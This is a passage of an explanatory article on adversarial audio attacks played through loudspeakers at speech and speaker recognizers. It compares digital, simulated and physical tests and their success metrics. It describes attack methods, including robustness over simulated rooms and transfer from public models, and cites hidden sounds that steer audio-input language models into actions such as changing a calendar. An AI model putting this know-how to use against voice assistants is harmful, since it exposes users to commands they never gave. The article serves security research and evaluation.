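# How well simulated and digital tests of audio attacks predict results over real loudspeakers

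## What is an over-the-air audio attack, and how is its success scored?

An over-the-air audio attack plays a specially altered sound through a loudspeaker to make a speech or speaker recognizer produce a wrong output. A microphone picks up the sound, and the recognizer returns a different sentence or speaker's name from the one a person in the room would have written down, or sometimes returns nothing. Researchers have built such sounds since the mid-2010s, mostly to learn how vulnerable voice assistants, transcription services and voice logins are. Many of their published success figures come from audio files that were never played through a loudspeaker. Whether those figures predict results on real equipment depends on what happens to the sound on its way to the recognizer and on what the researchers counted as success.

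### Recognizers and adversarial examples

A recognizer is a system that turns speech into text (speech recognition) or identifies who is speaking (speaker recognition). *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on both kinds, describes the steps they largely share. Software finds the parts of the recording that contain speech and filters out the high frequencies. It cuts what remains into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a few numbers that describe how its energy spreads across frequencies, weighted roughly as the ear weights them. A neural network converts those numbers into probabilities, such as that of each letter in each frame. A decoder then searches for the most likely words, turning a raw string like "llo-ockk" into "lock". A speaker recognizer needs no decoder and stops at the probabilities, one for each speaker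 it can identify.

An adversarial example is a recording altered so that a recognizer outputs something other than what people hear. In the usual notation $x$ is the original audio, $\delta$ the added disturbance and $f$ the recognizer, and the adversarial example is

$$x' = x + \delta .$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the recognizer returns an output $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, so that $f(x') = t$, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". An untargeted attacker succeeds if the recognizer returns anything else, while a targeted attacker might want "open", which is probably harder to get than a similar-sounding word such as "clock". In speaker recognition, an untargeted attacker needs to be identified as anyone else, while a targeted attacker needs to be identified as a specific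 person, such as Bob.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, set aside untargeted attacks because they often caused little more than spelling errors. That reason is weaker for language models that take audio as input. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked such models with both targeted sounds, which triggered a chosen behaviour such as a change to the user's calendar, and untargeted background sounds, which made the answers much worse.

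Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole system, including the network's internal weights, and can compute exactly how a small change in the audio shifts the output. With black-box access, the attacker knows only the task, such as English transcription, and must work from the system's answers or from a substitute. Grey-box access lies in between. Abdullah and colleagues add an extreme they call "no-box", in which the attacker can neither inspect nor query the system, as when a caller tries to defeat telephone surveillance. Commercial assistants are black boxes to nearly everyone outside the company, so attackers often build the example on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a recognizer it was not made for. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Whisper-small,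 a smaller version of OpenAI's openly available speech recognizer Whisper, and made its examples without using the target systems.

### From the file to the recognizer

*Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that works as a digital file but fails when played aloud. The original clip contains the words "this is for you". Once a small disturbance is added, DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer designed by Baidu, transcribes the file as "power off". When the same file is played through a loudspeaker and recorded, the transcript becomes "this is fo youd", which is close to the original words.

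A strong disturbance can distort the audio file itself by pushing the signal past the largest value digital audio can store, which cuts off the peaks (clipping). Before their playback tests in *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) removed examples that clipped too much to be replayed faithfully. The amplifier then sets the playback level and, when overdriven, flattens peaks and adds frequencies that were not in the file. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, which changes the balance of frequencies in the disturbance even when speech still sounds fine to a person.

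In the room, distance weakens the sound, other noises mix with it, and walls and furniture send back delayed copies. Engineers describe the reflections with a room impulse response $h$, which is what a microphone would record if a single click sounded at a given point in the room. The sound that arrives is approximately the original convolved with that response:

$$x_h(n) = \sum_{m=n-M+1}^{n} x(m)\, h(n-m)$$

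Each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the current played sample and the $M-1$ played samples before it, where $M$ is the length of the impulse response in samples. A disturbance tuned sample by sample therefore reaches the microphone with each sample mixed with earlier ones.

The microphone also has an uneven frequency response, adds electrical noise, and converts the sound back into a digital signal. *Metamorph* found that the response varied by 6 decibels between 2 and 4 kilohertz on an iPhone 8, compared with 3 decibels on a Samsung S7. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) applies the same filter twice, once before the room's effects to model the loudspeaker and once after them to model the microphone.

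The device may then process the signal before recognition starts. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists noise removal, detection of the segments that contain a voice, changes of sampling rate and a boost to high frequencies. This processing may remove part of the attacker's disturbance, but the noise removal can also be attacked. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden noise made four recent noise-suppression models produce unintelligible output, including in simulated playback.

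The recognizer also introduces a change, because it divides the audio into frames starting where the recording begins, and after playback that point never quite matches the start of the original file. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, randomly shifted the start of the audio while making their examples, because a disturbance can otherwise fit only one alignment.

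The *Metamorph* experiments tested the stages of the over-the-air path separately. The team played examples from an earlier attack, designed for files, in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb reflections. They used a good loudspeaker with a fairly flat response, half a metre from the receivers. Every transcript still contained wrong characters, so the hardware alone was enough to break the attack. In an ordinary office at eight metres, the same examples never succeeded. Loss of volume alone had no effect, since DeepSpeech evens out the level of its input. Background noise had little effect until it came within about 26 decibels of the attack sound. When the noise was louder than that, competing human voices did the most damage. These figures are historical, since they come from one recognizer that is now old and an attack that was not prepared for playback. But *Piggybacking on Perception*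 (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that take spoken input, still lists reverberation, background noise, hardware frequency response and the spread of sound through space as effects that realistic use adds.

### Success rate

The most quoted number is also the least standardized:

$$\text{success rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{cases counted as successful}}{\text{cases tried}}$$

Papers differ in what they count as a case and as a success. A case may be one playback or one adversarial example played several times, and papers have different rules for deciding whether repeated plays count as a success. *Metamorph* reports both a character success rate (the share of the target's characters transcribed correctly) and a transcript success rate (the share of whole transcripts that are correct). For an early version of the attack, the transcript rate dropped steeply between one and two metres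 while the character rate stayed near 90%.

Arithmetic explains most of that gap. "Power off" has nine characters, counting the space. If each character independently had a 0.9 probability of being transcribed as intended, the whole phrase would come out right with probability $0.9^9$, or about 39%, and a twenty-character command with probability 12%. Real errors cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that whole commands can succeed far less often than a 90% character rate suggests.

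"Success" can also refer to the optimization stage, before the attack is tested. Ettenhofer and colleagues report an average success rate of 94.5% for their baseline attack, which is the share of recordings for which the optimization found a working disturbance at least once. When they applied simulated room effects to the same examples, none produced its target phrase.

### Word error rate

Word error rate gives partial credit. One aligns the transcript with a reference text as favourably as possible, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words ($S$, $D$ and $I$), and divides by the number of words $N$ in the reference:

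$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a person in a recording says "we had lunch at noon", and an attacker wants the recognizer to return "turn off the kitchen light". The two sentences have five words each and no words in common.

| Transcript returned | WER against the attacker's target | WER against the true speech | Exact match with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn off the kitchen light | 0% | 100% | yes |
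| turn off the kitchen lights | 20% | 100% | no |
| turn on the kitchen light | 20% | 100% | no |
| we had lunch at noon | 100% | 0% | no |
| (nothing) | 100% | 100% | no |
| "thank you" six times over | 240% | 240% | no |

In the second row, one word of five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20% and the attack fails under an exact-match rule. Schönherr and colleagues apply that rule, counting a real attack as successful only if the word error rate is 0%. The rule is strict, since a voice assistant might well switch the lights off even if it heard the plural. The third row also has a word error rate of 20%, but its transcript gives the opposite command. Word error rate cannot distinguish the two because it weights every word equally.

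Whether a low or a high word error rate means success depends on the reference text. Schönherr and colleagues and Ettenhofer and colleagues measure errors against the attacker's target text, so a low rate means the attack succeeded. In an untargeted attack, errors are measured against the true speech, and a high rate means success. Liao and colleagues report that Whisper-small's word error rate was 4.75% on clean English speech and 75.43% on adversarial versions of it, which is a strong result for an untargeted attack but would be close to failure for a targeted one.

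The word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of words that nobody said. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports 164.2% for Whisper on Arabic speech. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, and a corrupted input can make it repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. A few such transcripts can raise an average a lot. A recognizer that outputs nothing makes only deletion errors and scores exactly 100%, so it may score lower than one that outputs many extra words, even though its failure looks more complete.

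An error rate just under 100% against the target can also occur when the attack has had no effect. In the physical tests by Ettenhofer and colleagues, the two attacks made without any room effects averaged slightly below 100%, which looks like slight success. But the transcripts showed that the attacks had changed nothing, and that some of the original sentences happened to resemble the target phrases. Scoring the untouched recording against the same target reveals this.

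### Signal-to-noise ratio

An attacker who may be as loud as necessary has an easy job, so papers also report the level of the original audio relative to the added disturbance. In decibels,

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_n x(n)^2}{\sum_n \delta(n)^2}$$

and a lower value means a louder disturbance. At 0 decibels the two carry equal energy, and at 20 the speech carries a hundred times more. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, fooled Whisper at 35 to 45 decibels, where the disturbance has somewhere between a three-thousandth and a thirty-thousandth of the energy of the speech. Schönherr and colleagues use a segmental version, which computes the ratio over short stretches of audio and averages the results in decibels. Their examples built on speech recordings averaged between 3.2 and 7.7 decibels, depending on the settings, when they did not also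 constrain the disturbance to be hard to hear. The two scales are not quite the same, but the difference in loudness is plainly large.

The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure of whether people would notice an attack. Ettenhofer and colleagues tested this with 25 listeners. Their baseline attack had a ratio of 22.74 decibels, and listeners judged its examples clean 14% of the time. A second version hid its disturbance at frequencies that louder sounds mask. Its ratio was much worse, at 7.06 decibels, yet listeners judged its examples clean 36% of the time.

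The abbreviation also covers more than one quantity. *Metamorph* gives a working condition of more than 25 decibels, which compares the attack sound with the surrounding noise and does not measure how well the disturbance is concealed in the speech. The ratio also depends on where it is measured, because a bystander near the loudspeaker and a microphone across the room receive different mixtures. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, therefore propose a two-part ratio that separates how well the attack is concealed at its source from how well it works at the receiving device.

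### The missing term

None of these formulas has a term for the playback path, so a 90% success rate can come from a digital test, where the recognizer receives the file directly, a simulated test, where software adds the effects of a room, or a physical test with a real loudspeaker and microphone. Table labels do not always show which kind of test was run. *AS2T* (2022), an attack on speaker recognition, lists "over-the-air" success rates from tests in which, according to its text, software supplied both the room and the noise. Interpreting a reported rate therefore requires knowing which stages between the file and the recognizer the test included.

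## What does each kind of playback test include and leave out?

Researchers test audio attacks in roughly seven ways, from feeding a file directly to the recognizer to playing sound at a commercial voice assistant. The table lists them in approximate order of realism. "Device processing" means anything the receiving product does to the sound before recognition, such as adjusting its level, suppressing noise or combining signals from several microphones.

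| Test | Loudspeaker | Room reflections | Background noise | Microphone | Device processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital file | no | no | no | no | no |
| Simulated room | only if modelled | modelled | only if added | only if modelled | no |
| Measured room response, applied in software | partly | real, for one pair of positions | only if added | partly | no |
| Cable from player to recorder | no | no | no | no | only if the cable feeds the product itself |
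| Anechoic chamber | yes | almost none | very little | yes | depends on the receiver |
| Playback and re-recording | yes | yes | yes | yes | only the recorder's own |
| Live playback to a commercial device | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table's order is only approximate, because a test does not always include everything that the tests above it include. For example, a test in an anechoic chamber uses a loudspeaker but removes almost all of the room reflections that a simulation models, and the simulation often leaves out the loudspeaker. An attack can therefore succeed in either test and fail in the other.

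### Digital files

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) calls the digital test "over-the-line", and Abdullah and colleagues use "over-line" in the same sense. The term is easy to misread because it suggests a cable. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses "over-the-line attacks" to mean attacks with audio sent down a telephone line.

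An attacker with white-box access almost always succeeds in a digital test. Qin and colleagues took 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and altered each one to be transcribed as a different sentence of about the same length from the collection. Lingvo, a speech recognizer from Google, returned the target sentence for all 1,000. By comparison, it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

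In a digital test, the attacker's software runs the recognizer on a file repeatedly, adjusting the samples until the transcript matches the target. The test then feeds the same file to the same recognizer. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made DeepSpeech return "open the door" for all of 100 randomly chosen LibriSpeech files. A score of 100% in this setting means that a suitable disturbance exists and that the search can find it, but it is almost no evidence that the attack would work when played over a loudspeaker.

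A digital test is harder to pass when the attacker cannot inspect the recognizer, as when Wang and colleagues uploaded files to the speech-to-text services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Such a test measures transfer and includes any processing the service applies to an upload, but it leaves out playing the audio aloud.

### Simulated rooms

Many simulators treat the room as an empty box and use the image source method, which Jont Allen and David Berkley published in 1979. The method assumes that a flat wall reflects sound roughly as a mirror reflects light. The echo reaches the microphone as though it came straight from a second loudspeaker, the "image", as far behind the wall as the real one is in front of it.

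Suppose the loudspeaker and microphone are 3 metres apart and each is 2 metres from the same wall. The image is then 4 metres from the real loudspeaker, at a right angle to the line between loudspeaker and microphone, so its sound travels $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ metres to the microphone. At 343 metres per second, the echo arrives 5.8 milliseconds after the direct sound, or 93 samples later at 16,000 samples per second. The longer path reduces the echo's amplitude to 3/5 of the direct sound's, and if the wall reflects 80% of the amplitude that hits it, the echo reaches the microphone at 0.48 of the direct sound's amplitude.

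Each image has images of its own in the other walls. A box-shaped room has 6 images for sound that bounces once, 18 for sound that bounces twice and 38 for three bounces. For every image $k$ the simulator computes a delay and a strength,

$$\tau_k = \frac{d_k}{c}, \qquad a_k = \frac{\beta_k}{4\pi d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from the image to the microphone, $c$ is the speed of sound and $\beta_k$ multiplies together the reflection factors of all the walls on that path. Adding up these delayed, weakened clicks gives the room impulse response $r$.

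The simulator then convolves the audio with this response, $y = x * r$, which means that it adds up one copy of the audio for every click. Take a disturbance of three samples, $(4, 2, -2)$, and a room response of $(1, 0, 0.5)$, in which a half-strength echo follows the direct sound two samples later:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
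| What the microphone receives | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The attacker needed −2 in the third position but got 0 because the echo of the first sample cancelled it. The echo also added two samples after the disturbance should have ended. In a real room, thousands of echoes alter the signal in these ways at once.

The user of a simulator usually chooses a reverberation time, which is how long sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, or to a thousandth of its amplitude. The software then works out how reflective the walls must be. In an ordinary room the fall takes several tenths of a second, but researchers may cut the simulated response off earlier to save computing time. Schönherr and colleagues tried lengths of 512, 1,024 and 8,192 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, the shortest covers 32 milliseconds and the longest about half a second. With a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, the shortest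 they used in their laboratory, sound that decays steadily has dropped by less than 5 decibels after 32 milliseconds. The 512-sample version therefore leaves out most of the reverberation, but computing with the 8,192-sample version took four times as long.

An example tuned to one simulated room may well fail in the next, so researchers average over many rooms while they make it. In symbols, they look for a disturbance that minimizes

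$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{R}}\big[\,\ell\big(f((x+\delta) * r),\, t\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the recognizer's output is from the target $t$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a range of room sizes, positions and reverberation times from which the software keeps drawing at random. The method comes from image recognition, where, as Schönherr and colleagues recount, it produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. Qin and colleagues drew 1,000 random rooms for making their examples and another 100 for testing them. The test rooms were new, but they came from the same simulator with the same settings, so the test measured whether an attack carried over from some empty boxes to others.

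Their results for 100 recordings show how much even this limited change matters:

| Audio in the simulated test rooms | Exact transcripts | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched speech, scored against the true text | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Examples made for files, scored against the target | 0% | not given |
| Robust examples, smaller disturbance | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Robust examples, larger disturbance | 64.64% | 13.83% |
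| Robust examples, made harder to hear | 49.65% | 22.98% |

Examples that worked every time when tested as audio files never worked in a simulated room. The simulator added only reverberation, so that alone must have caused the failures. The robust examples produced exact transcripts about twice as often as untouched speech did in the same rooms.

The 49.65% figure appears to cover only the 81% of robust examples that could be made less audible without losing their robustness. If the other 19% had counted as failures, the figure would have been about 40%. In a listening test, people still heard noise in 83% of the examples, compared with 6% of the clean recordings.

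Qin and colleagues give no success rate for a real loudspeaker. In their conclusion, they write that the robust examples "do not play fully over-the-air, despite working in simulated room environments". They also say that they did not completely achieve their goal of robustness to playback.

Convolution with a fixed response can represent only effects that treat loud and quiet sounds alike and stay the same over time. The uneven frequency response of a loudspeaker or microphone is one such effect, and a simulator can add it as another filter. *AS2T*, for example, models equipment response and several levels of background noise as well as reverberation. Many simulators omit equipment response and background noise.

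Other stages do not fit the formula at all, because their effect depends on the signal:

- An overdriven amplifier or loudspeaker distorts the sound, and a microphone that is too close clips it.
- Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down, so it can change the balance between different parts of an attack.
- Noise suppression estimates which parts of the sound are speech and removes much of the rest. An adversarial disturbance may look like either.
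- A microphone array records several versions of the sound, each with its own room response, and the product combines them in a way that can favour one direction.

Szurley and Kolter acknowledge that they did not account for the microphone arrays and noise reduction found in most home devices, and they expect these to weaken their attack severely.

A simulated success rate is often a sensible guess for the upper limit on the real one, but the real rate can be higher. A simulator that places the microphone anywhere in a large, echoing room can be a harder test than a real loudspeaker half a metre away, where the direct sound is much louder than the reflections.

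### Measured responses applied in software

Researchers can also measure a room response instead of computing it. In the *Metamorph* experiments, Chen and colleagues played a tone that swept across the audible range, recorded it on a phone in an office, a corridor and a home, and divided the recording's spectrum by the original's. Anyone can then apply the result to other audio with the same convolution as before.

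A measured response captures the effects of real walls and furniture. Chen and colleagues point out that it also captures the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone used for the measurement. Including this hardware is an advantage over a plain simulator if the attack will use similar equipment, but a possible source of error if it will not. A measured response does not capture clipping, changing gain or noise suppression.

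The measurement also holds for only one pair of positions. Chen and colleagues measured three places and found similar responses at half a metre from the loudspeaker, because the direct sound was much stronger than the echoes. At eight metres, the office and the corridor differed clearly. Responses measured close to the loudspeaker will therefore make rooms look more alike than they are.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, gathered 615 measured responses from public databases built mainly for research on removing reverberation from speech. They used the responses to make their adversarial examples, then tested the examples with real playback. Schönherr and colleagues applied a measured response to both the original audio and the disturbance before computing the signal-to-noise ratio, so that the ratio would describe what a listener in the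 room hears. Their examples adapted to the laboratory did worse there than examples made for random simulated rooms, with higher average word error rates.

### Cable from player to recorder

In a cable test, the player's output runs straight into the recorder's input. Cable tests rarely appear in the literature on audio attacks. The attack tables in the surveys by Abdullah and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues have no category for them, and when papers report results "over the line", the term generally refers to tests that use audio files.

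A cable test would still be useful because it converts the audio to an electrical signal and back to digital. It therefore includes the playback level, clipping at the input, electrical noise, any change of sampling rate and a new starting point for the recording. If an attack fails under these conditions, the room did not cause the failure. If it works over a cable but fails through the air, the cause must be the loudspeaker, the room, the background noise or the microphone. Where a product accepts an external input and applies its gain control and noise suppression to it, researchers could also use a cable to test those features without any acoustics.

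A test over a cable skips every acoustic stage, so it cannot show that an attack would work in a room. It also cannot test a microphone array in the usual way, because one cable delivers one signal and the array depends on small differences between several signals.

Some researchers test attacks over telephone networks. Abdullah and colleagues list compression, lost packets, irregular timing and interference among the effects of these networks on audio. These effects are hard for an attack to survive, but a test over a phone line leaves out the echoes of a room and the frequency response of a loudspeaker.

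### Anechoic chambers

Szurley and Kolter ran their playback tests in an anechoic chamber, although their abstract describes attacks that are robust "when played over a speaker in multiple environments". They had made the examples with a room simulator. They used good equipment, with a hi-fi loudspeaker, a separate amplifier and a microphone designed for acoustic measurement. The chamber's noise level was 36 decibels, weighted for human hearing.

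The researchers started with the microphone close to the loudspeaker and moved it away in steps, running three tests at each level. Error rates were highest at the closest position, where the sound was so loud that the microphone clipped, cutting off part of the disturbance and sometimes part of the original speech. Errors declined as the distance grew and the level fell. In most discussions of playback, shorter distances are easier, so this result is an exception.

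In a second test, one loudspeaker played the original audio and another played the disturbance. The loudspeakers stood 4 inches (10 centimetres) apart, with the microphone 6 inches (15 centimetres) away. Three of four trials gave a perfect transcript when a language model helped correct the output.

Their error figures are hard to interpret. They report an average word error rate of 0.5 for those four trials. Three trials scored zero, so the fourth must have scored 2.0. That cannot mean 2%, because a single wrong word in a short command already gives an error rate of tens of percent. It could mean two wrong words, or 200% under the paper's own formula. The same ambiguity affects the single-loudspeaker test, where they report word error rates of 3.0 and 4.0 at moderate levels, depending on how they decoded the output. If those figures are also counts or ratios, the typical transcript was far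 from the target.

Schönherr and colleagues argue that the chamber "effectively reproduces the effect of directly feeding the attack" into the recognizer, so the results cannot stand in for those from a real room. They are right about echoes, since the chamber is a less demanding test than the simulator for an example built to survive simulated reverberation.

But the objection goes too far when it equates a chamber test with a file test, because the chamber test includes a real loudspeaker and microphone. Clipping at the microphone spoiled the attack at close range, which cannot happen when a file is tested without a microphone. The chamber tests by Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence, because the hardware alone made examples designed for files fail. A chamber is mainly useful for testing whether an attack survives a particular loudspeaker and microphone, whose effects room simulators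 often leave out.

### Playback and re-recording

In the most common physical test, researchers play the audio through a loudspeaker in an ordinary room, record it, and later give the recording to the recognizer as a file. This includes the whole acoustic path, and it lets the researchers see the full transcript and run the same recording through other recognizers. The test leaves out most of what a voice assistant does between its microphones and its recognizer. For example, a plain studio microphone plugged into a computer has no array and may do no noise suppression.

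Yakura and Sakuma ran one of the first tests of this kind against a recognizer based on a recurrent neural network, DeepSpeech. They hid three short phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in two four-second music clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a pop song with vocals. In a meeting room, they played each example ten times through a small portable loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. They also broadcast the examples by FM radio to a portable receiver in the same room and recorded its output. The radio test adds transmission distortion and a second, cheaper loudspeaker.

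Each of the six combinations of clip and phrase had an example that worked in all ten plays over the loudspeaker and all ten over the radio. The disturbances in these examples were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 decibels. Quieter versions succeeded in 60% to 90% of plays over the loudspeaker and 50% to 100% over the radio.

For one combination of clip and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours in a quiet room without interruption. They give this as the reason for testing only three phrases. They reported the version with the quietest disturbance among those that reached 100% success, and they describe no fresh round of plays to confirm it. A version that works 80% of the time has about a one in nine chance of succeeding in all ten plays, so among hundreds of versions some will look perfect by luck. Schönherr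 and colleagues add that an attacker who must play intermediate versions in the room needs access to that room, and that the results cover only one arrangement of it.

In the same experiments, Yakura and Sakuma made examples using every combination of three simulated effects: the limited range of frequencies that ordinary equipment handles well, room echoes and random noise. Without the echoes, they could still produce a working attack, but it needed a disturbance more powerful than the music. Without the frequency limit, no attack worked. This suggests that, at half a metre, a simulation loses more by omitting the limits of the equipment than by omitting the room's echoes.

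A re-recording test also needs unaltered audio as a control, because playback makes recognizers worse at ordinary speech too. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020), the researchers placed a studio microphone only 10 centimetres from a loudspeaker in a furnished home and recorded each file twenty times. DeepSpeech generally failed to transcribe even the unaltered originals. For most settings, the adversarial examples came about as close to their target text as the originals came to their correct transcripts. Without the control, a reader would have blamed the attack for errors that came from the recognizer's trouble with any sound from that set-up.

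The clean-speech control is even more important for untargeted attacks, since errors caused by playback would count as success. In their 2026 tests, Liao and colleagues played 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker to smartphones. Clean speech had a word error rate of 7.45% after re-recording, against 78.23% for the adversarial versions, so playback can explain only a small part of the errors. However, the volume was fixed and the phone faced the loudspeaker, which are favourable conditions.

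Few researchers test the same examples both in a simulator and over a real loudspeaker. Ettenhofer and colleagues did, with ten transformations and ten recordings per file. When a paper reports only one of these tests, readers cannot tell how well a simulator predicts the physical result.

### Live playback to a commercial device

In the most realistic test, the researcher plays the sound to a phone or smart speaker and watches what it does. The sound has to pass through the product's own microphones and processing, and then through a recognizer that the attacker has usually never seen. The assistant may have to hear its wake word first, and it may reject a command as too noisy. Wang and colleagues tried several known attacks on five assistants, with little success. They counted a playback against speech recognition as successful only if the device carried out the malicious command.

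This realism makes a failure difficult to explain. The researcher sees that the assistant did nothing, or did the wrong thing, but cannot inspect the signal at each stage. After one failure, Wang and colleagues played the plain spoken command inside the same music at the same power, and the assistants understood it. The music had not masked the command, so they suspected that the devices' processing had removed the hidden disturbance, but they could not check. A live test is also harder to repeat than a test on a saved recording, because the manufacturer can change the product at any time.

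Even a live test can use easy conditions. In some of their trials, Wang and colleagues put the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone and played the sound at about 75 decibels, somewhat louder than normal conversation. The target can also be unclear, since "an attack on Google" may mean either playing sound at a Google Home speaker or uploading a file to Google's cloud service, and these tests are at opposite ends of the table above.

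### How many attacks were tested through the air?

Wang and colleagues' table of 30 attacks on speech recognition gives a rough count by type of transmission. They mark all 30 for digital transmission, 19 for airborne and 2 for cellular. According to the caption, the marks show feasibility, so a marked attack was not necessarily tested that way. The airborne column also combines very different tests, including Szurley and Kolter's in an anechoic chamber.

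One of the 19 is the attack by Qin and colleagues, who wrote that their examples did not fully work over the air and reported results only from simulated rooms. It has the same filled circle under "airborne" as the attack that Yakura and Sakuma played through a loudspeaker and a radio.

The earlier survey by Abdullah and colleagues lists Qin's attack as tested only with files. It marks 8 of its 18 entries as tested over the air, but one of these, Light Commands, reaches the microphone by laser instead of sound. Thirteen attacks appear in both this survey and the one by Wang and colleagues. The surveys disagree about three of them (Qin's, Houdini and Kenansville), which only Wang and colleagues mark as tested over the air.

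The original paper shows how Qin's attack was tested. Abdullah and colleagues list Kenansville under files and telephone, and their entry deserves more trust because three of them helped create the attack. Houdini is less clear because Yakura and Sakuma describe it as an attack on the Google Voice application, which could mean either playback or a file.

Wang and colleagues probably also made an error in the other direction when they marked an attack on Amazon's Alexa as digital only, because the paper describing it is titled "Adversarial music: Real world audio adversary against wake-word detection system". Correcting such errors would change the total of 19 by only one or two, but it matters to anyone looking up a particular attack.

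The wording of the original papers makes such mistakes easy. Qin and colleagues label their simulated results "over-the-air simulation", and their conclusion describes examples that remain effective "after being played over-the-air", mentioning the simulator only in the brackets that follow. The "over-the-air" table labels in *AS2T* can be misread in the same way. A survey author filling in a yes-or-no column for dozens of papers can easily read such wording as a yes.

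## How much success is lost when the same attack leaves the simulator, and why?

The loss can range from none to total. Ettenhofer and colleagues built an attack that produced its exact target phrase in 86% of simulated tests but never over a real loudspeaker. Some attacks on speaker recognizers, however, have succeeded every time after passing through a loudspeaker and a phone, even though they were made without accounting for the effects of playback.

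Averages across papers cannot explain a spread like that, because the papers differ in recognizer, equipment and scoring. The useful evidence comes from studies that tested one attack under at least two conditions. Much of it concerns speaker verification, in which a recognizer compares a voice with a stored sample and accepts the speaker if a similarity score reaches a threshold. *AdvSV* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacked four such recognizers and played the resulting audio through three loudspeakers to three phones. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) did the same on a larger scale and called the collection AdvSV 2.0. *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) played one reusable disturbance while a person was talking. *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against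 Speaker Recognition Systems* (Zhuohang Li, Cong Shi and colleagues, 2020) estimated a room's response and built it into the adversarial examples.

| Attack | What counted as success | Before | After | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, robust attack | exact four-word phrase | 86.16%, simulated rooms | 0%, played in an office | nothing |
| *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* | exact phrase | all of 700+ simulated rooms | 40%, played | the simulated rooms were those used to make the example |
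| Li, Shi and colleagues | misled speaker recognizer | 98%, files | 50%, played | headline rates only |
| Wang and colleagues, AdvSV: RawNet | accepted as the chosen person | 98.9%, files | 17.2–31.9%, played | nothing |
| AdvSV: the other three recognizers | same | 100%, files | 98.7–100%, played | nothing |
| Wang and colleagues, AdvSV 2.0: RawNet | same | 100%, files | 33.5%, played | nothing |
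| AdvSV 2.0: the other three recognizers | same | 100%, files | 100%, played | nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | same | 98.65%, files | 100%, played | the speakers, and a larger permitted disturbance |
| *AS2T* | any wrong speaker | 85.3%, simulated rooms | 80.0%, measured responses in software | room sizes and distances |
| Liao and colleagues | word errors of any kind | 75.43% word error rate, files | 78.23% word error rate, played | the recordings |

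### Exact phrases in a small office

Ettenhofer and colleagues attacked a speech recognizer from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain. The recognizer gets about 3% of words wrong on LibriSpeech. They chose 50 recordings that it transcribed correctly, apart from minor errors, such as in names, and tried to alter each one so that the recognizer would output each of four different phrases. In the robust version of the attack, each step of the search used eight copies of the audio, each with a different room response, a little noise and a shifted starting point. A neural network called FAST-RIR generated new room responses at every step, for rooms with reverberation times between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds.

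The physical test used a loudspeaker and a microphone 50 centimetres apart on a desk in a small, fairly quiet office, and every file was played ten times.

| Target phrase | Recordings for which the search found an example | Word error rate, simulated | Word error rate, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please open the door | 98% | 12.46% | 95.03% |
| It is manifest that man is now subject | 54% | 50.04% | 95.97% |
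| But the bear maintained the seat it had taken | 86% | 23.20% | 91.91% |
| Their assumed character changed with their changing opportunities | 48% | 60.44% | 98.23% |

No playback of any phrase was transcribed as the exact target. Single words from the target often appeared in the transcripts, more often than with the versions made without room effects. The phrase about the bear did best in the office, but it contains many common words such as "the" and "it", which can match the original speech by accident.

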